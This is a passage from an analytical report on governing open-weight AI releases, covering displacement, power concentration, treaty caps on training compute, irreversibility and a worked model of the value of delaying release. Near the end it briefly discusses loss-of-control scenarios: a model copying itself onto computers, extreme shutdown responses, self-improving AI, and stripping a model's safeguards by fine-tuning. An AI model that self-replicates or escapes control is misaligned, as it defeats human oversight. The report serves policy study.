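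Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but the problem it described is real. A developer of closed models can reduce it by approving trusted security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This helps only teams that join before an attack, and a small hospital or local council is unlikely to have joined. A legislature could also let security teams keep using a model that it removed from public sites. That would preserve most of the benefit for defenders but leave more copies that someone could leak.

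### Whether restrictions only hide the problem

People who can't get a model from a well-known site may go somewhere with fewer rules, as Gomes expects. A large American cloud company can close a customer's account and answer a court order, but an anonymous service abroad may keep no records. A ban could therefore leave the police knowing less about misuse than they did before.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people give up instead of moving to another service. Suppose 100 people misuse a model through a cloud service that catches 20 of them, so 80 carry on. After a ban, 60 lose interest and 40 move to a foreign service, where investigators catch only 5 percent, or two people. That leaves 38, fewer than half as many as before. But if all 100 are determined enough to move, 95 carry on, which is 15 more than before the ban. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate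 how the same restriction could reduce fraud and increase the danger from a few committed groups.

Displacement is also less of a problem for restrictions on companies. A bank or hospital that learns a model is illegal will probably switch to a legal one and is very unlikely to turn to a smuggler. But foreign companies outside the ban could keep using it, which is why the industry letter warns that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that American rules that penalise open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

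### Whether restrictions concentrate power

If a government allowed only closed models at the frontier, a handful of companies would decide who could use the best AI, at what price and for what purposes. A fault or a break-in at one of them could affect millions of customers. The letter's signatories stress this danger, and the American order of June is an example, though they don't mention it. Customers in Germany or India who had built businesses on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of an American security concern. Such an order would not have cut off a company that ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. The government's ability to switch off a closed model is a safeguard against misuse, but foreign customers have good reason to see it as a threat.

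Open weights don't fully remove this dependence. Sharma points out that a country can keep a downloaded model forever but still relies on the developer for the next model, and usually on foreign chips and cloud services. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

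A rule aimed at dangerous abilities would concentrate power less than a ban on all open weights. Amodei favours proposals that would test only the most capable models and exempt those from start-ups and universities, which would leave most open-weight models unaffected. But the strongest open models might fail the tests more often than closed ones, since the developer of a closed model can rely on safeguards that users can't remove. The best abilities would then stay with a few companies, at least until open developers found safeguards that still work after the weights are published. People who worry about concentration of power have reason to ask who would run the tests and whether a developer could appeal.

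Every country with a developer near the frontier would also need to require testing before release, as Amodei acknowledges. If the United States tested its own models strictly and China didn't, the next dangerous weights would probably come from China, and Americans could download them as easily as anyone else. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate at least on preventing biological attacks, because a pandemic would threaten China too. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither gives one government a say over the other's releases.

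## Which limits survive a release, and whether release is the decisive moment

No government can count on stopping its rivals' releases, so it matters which aims it could still pursue after a release. Some aims fail if a single copy of the model survives, while others require only that few people use it or that nobody trains a stronger one.

### Keeping a capability from everyone, or from most people

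A government that wants nobody to have a dangerous ability has almost certainly failed once the weights are public. One surviving copy and two ordinary AI servers are enough to run some of the largest open models. Even if the government registered every such server, searched private premises and persuaded every other country to do the same, it could not prove that the last copy was gone. It has a better chance if it can instead control a physical ingredient the ability requires, such as made-to-order DNA.

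Keeping the ability from most people is still possible for a while. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A release reaches all four groups at once. Banning websites from hosting the model mainly affects ordinary users, most of whom probably mean no harm.

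*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by 18 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations, points out that an open model does less to broaden access if it is expensive to run. The experts count this as a shortcoming, but when a model is dangerous, the expense provides some protection without any government action. That protection lasts only until a smaller model has the same ability.

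### Capping further development

A limit on training stronger models survives a release better than any limit on who has the weights. Barnett and colleagues distinguish three powers a government might need: to restrict training, to restrict further training of a finished model, and to restrict inference. Once the weights are public, a government loses most of its power over inference and over small changes to the model, because both take few chips, while training the next frontier model still takes thousands.

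One proposal from Barnett and colleagues is to stop making AI chips altogether. Rival governments could check that each other's chip factories were idle without knowing who had copies of any model. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if nobody restricted research or monitored existing chips. That seems optimistic, because if training methods improve threefold each year, the low end of the estimates, then after five years the chips already in use could match what 243 times as many chips could do today. The halt would also deny new chips to everyone who uses AI harmlessly.

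### Preventing mass use

Some harms arise because many people use the same model for ordinary work. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model could make many products fail together. A government could order companies to stop using the flawed model, and most would obey. Amodei's objection that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses matters little here, because businesses are the users the government wants to reach.

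Large-scale use also requires data centres, which inspectors can find and check for forbidden work or unapproved models. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, especially if inspectors look at the work itself.

Withdrawing a model probably becomes politically harder the longer people use it. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and a government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for five years than for five weeks. A government that acted slowly could therefore lose this limit even if it knew where every large user was.

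### Limiting the harm

Regulators can also still set safety rules for products built on a model after its release. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that regulators should place duties on whoever can still prevent harm at each stage. A model may write a command that deletes a company's database, but the people who build the product decide whether the command can run, whether it needs approval and whether it can be undone. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

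Such rules help with accidents and careless products. A criminal who sets up the model himself will ignore them, so the government has to protect potential victims, for instance with vaccines or more secure networks. It can still do this after a release, but the work may cost too much or take too long. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

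### A treaty that accepts existing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models but try to stop anyone from training stronger ones. It would allow no more than 10²⁴ operations for training a new model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. They considered it infeasible to stop people from using these models because the weights of many would already be public. Diplomats made a similar choice from 1956, when they turned from existing stocks of fissile material to future production.

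The draft would instead limit how much anyone could improve these models. It would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for a new one. Anyone planning to use more than 10²² operations would have to report the plan in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Governments would struggle to enforce the cap on small clusters. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, would reach the cap of 10²³ operations in 73 days. Training runs far below the cap can also matter. The fine-tuning that nearly doubled an Alibaba model's score in a mathematics competition took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations at the same speed, which is one four-thousandth of the cap. The draft could stop a developer from rebuilding an old model on a large scale, but it would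 not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards or training it in a new speciality.

Scher and colleagues accepted this because existing models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Models have improved a great deal since then, so governments would have to make that judgement again before signing.

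### When the released model is itself dangerous

The draft would fail if one of the models it left in circulation turned out to be dangerous. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help people develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. This definition can cover models that seem harmless at release, but it is hard to apply because it depends on modifications that perhaps nobody has tried yet.

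Buytaert wrote in the summer of 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made mass-casualty harm much easier, though he thought it was only a matter of time. If such a model appeared, the cap on training would still prevent worse ones, but people could run the dangerous model on any undeclared cluster, so governments would have to control inference as well. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. Frontier training uses thousands of chips for months, whereas a request for help with a pathogen uses the hardware in much the same way as any other request. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers from monitoring, but they would reconsider if sufficiently advanced models had already spread.

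A released model that could do AI research would also make the draft's ban on research into better training methods harder to enforce. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and keeping track of where they work. This is plausible while the leading companies have roughly 5,000 researchers between them, as Scher and colleagues estimate. It would be much less plausible if anyone with two servers could run a model that does competent AI research.

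### Whether training is the decisive moment

Zhang treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary, because the developer cannot reverse it. Barnett thinks governments may lose control earlier. He lists fifteen developments that could stop them from restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate without people; better training methods; entirely new ways of building AI |
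| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Barnett thinks eight of the other developments, including chip smuggling and better training methods, could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. Because no one can verify that such a model has been deleted, he rates training it as almost impossible to reverse, the same as releasing it.

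Barnett does say that a release makes restraint "even harder", but the shared rating hides a large practical difference. Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, but it could still choose who used the model. In June, the US government could still cut off access to two other Anthropic models by writing to the company. The decisive moment had not come for a government trying to keep hacking tools from criminals, but it may already have passed for a Chinese government that wanted proof that no American agency had a copy.

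The case for treating training as the decisive moment is stronger if the main danger is AI that improves itself. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that leading companies could lose control of such a model without releasing it. It adds that their internal models are far ahead of open ones at AI research, and that a smaller developer who downloaded an open model would lack the computing power to catch up. This conclusion suits danielms's employer, which serves open-weight models. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, also see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better support, because OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them.

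Release would matter more if a dangerous model could find computers on its own and copy itself onto them. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses to such a model, including shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He warns that even these might not be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

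### The spread of methods and chips

If many people could soon build the same model themselves, neither training nor releasing it would be decisive for long. Barnett considers improvements in training methods almost impossible to reverse. Published techniques, like published weights, can't be withdrawn. Leading companies and smaller groups also keep publishing research on how to train one model across many sites, which makes limits on large clusters less useful.

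Chips are easier to take back than methods. A government could find hidden chips and move them to monitored data centres, though Barnett expects this would require a lot of political support. He thinks the loss of control over chips could become effectively irreversible if they spread widely enough.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it will be almost six years before a sixteen-chip cluster can train a model that takes 10,000 chips today. Someone who owns such a cluster can run the same model as soon as its developer publishes the weights, provided it fits in memory. The release therefore determines whether that person has the model's capabilities during those six years, unless another developer publishes an equivalent model first.

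Barnett concludes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Governments may also recognise a threshold only after crossing it. He therefore advises them to act early. That advice is sensible for fairly cheap measures such as tracking chips, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how long to hold back a useful model, because the same uncertainty could justify waiting at any time.

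### When an equivalent model is about to appear

The marginal-risk view is that a release changes little if people already have an equally capable model or soon will. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that because the company could do so little after publication, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to the harm already possible with existing technology. They found that on most of their biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Two of the rival models came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the comparison was changing even during the study.

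The result depends on which models a developer chooses for comparison. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 therefore increased what people could do compared with other open models, but not compared with closed ones.

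How a model compares with its rivals also depends on the test. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws. On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, it was six to seven months behind. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

Two equally capable models can also carry different risks. Saxe argues that hackers who used closed models risked revealing their methods and targets to the provider, and that this seems to have limited their use of AI. Hackers can run GLM-5.2 without anyone watching. For an attacker who depends on secrecy, a closed model of equal ability is a poor substitute, so comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models understates the risk the release adds.

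Developers who rely on the marginal-risk argument can also bring about the releases they predict. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, both models come out, even if both developers would have preferred that neither did. These expectations may be wrong. Beijing's policy was still unsettled when Webster wrote in August 2026, so American developers could not be sure that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models.

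### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices of this kind since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that no one could later restore. They showed that anyone who expects to learn more about the consequences should count the lost chance to act on that knowledge against developing now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

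An invented example shows how the argument applies to model weights. Suppose that a release brings society benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is also a probability of 0.1 that the model is dangerous, in which case it does harm worth 100 in each period. The expected value of publishing now is:

*2 × (10 − 0.1 × 100) = 0*

If the developer waits one period, learns whether the model is dangerous and publishes it only if it is safe, the expected value is:

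*0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9*

Waiting is better by 9, entirely because of what the developer would learn. If the developer's tests would catch a dangerous model only half the time, the advantage would fall to 4.5.

A rival can also remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose another company will publish an equivalent model in the second period whatever the first developer does. Society then gets the second period's benefits and risks either way. Waiting changes only the first period, which has an expected value of 10 − 10 = 0, so the advantage falls to 0. If the rival publishes with probability *r*, the advantage is 9 × (1 − *r*), so an agreement that made the rival less likely to publish would make waiting more valuable.

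Waiting can still help when the rival is certain to publish, if defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous model would do harm worth 200 in the first period, when defenders are unprepared, and 100 in the second. Publishing now would be worth (10 − 20) + (10 − 10) = −10, while waiting would be worth 0.

### What waiting costs

In the example, the model is safe 90 percent of the time, and in those cases society loses a period of benefits by waiting and avoids no harm. If those benefits were worth 20 per period instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 20 and waiting would be worth 18. Waiting is better only when the benefits are below about 18.2 per period.

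The developer could also offer the model through its own servers during the first period, then publish the weights if the model proved safe and withdraw it if not. If this gave society the same benefits and harms as publishing for that period, the three choices would compare as follows, with no rival:

| Choice | Benefits of 10 per period | Benefits of 20 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0 | 20 |
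| Wait, then publish if safe | 9 | 18 |
| Offer access through servers, then publish if safe | 9 | 28 |

Access through servers does at least as well as either alternative because the developer can still withdraw the model. This is a good argument for staged releases like those of Large 4 and GLM-5.3, if the first stage lasts long enough for the developer to learn something.

The comparison somewhat overstates the case for the hosted model, because some benefits of open weights depend on having the file. Tse and colleagues mention users who must keep sensitive data on their own premises or lack a reliable internet connection, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers and users download the model first, which would preserve many of these benefits but create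 more copies that someone could leak.

Keeping a model closed also has risks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the industry letter's warning that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A developer that delays release to finish testing should count these risks too, especially if a thief might publish the weights before the tests are done.

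A government that restricts a whole class of models also has to decide when to lift the restriction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI companies could spend the restricted period preparing to resume at full speed. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify what has to be true before development can safely continue.

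A single developer has much less time to decide. AISI found that the best open model was only four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so a company that holds back a leading model for a year should expect someone else to publish a similar one first.
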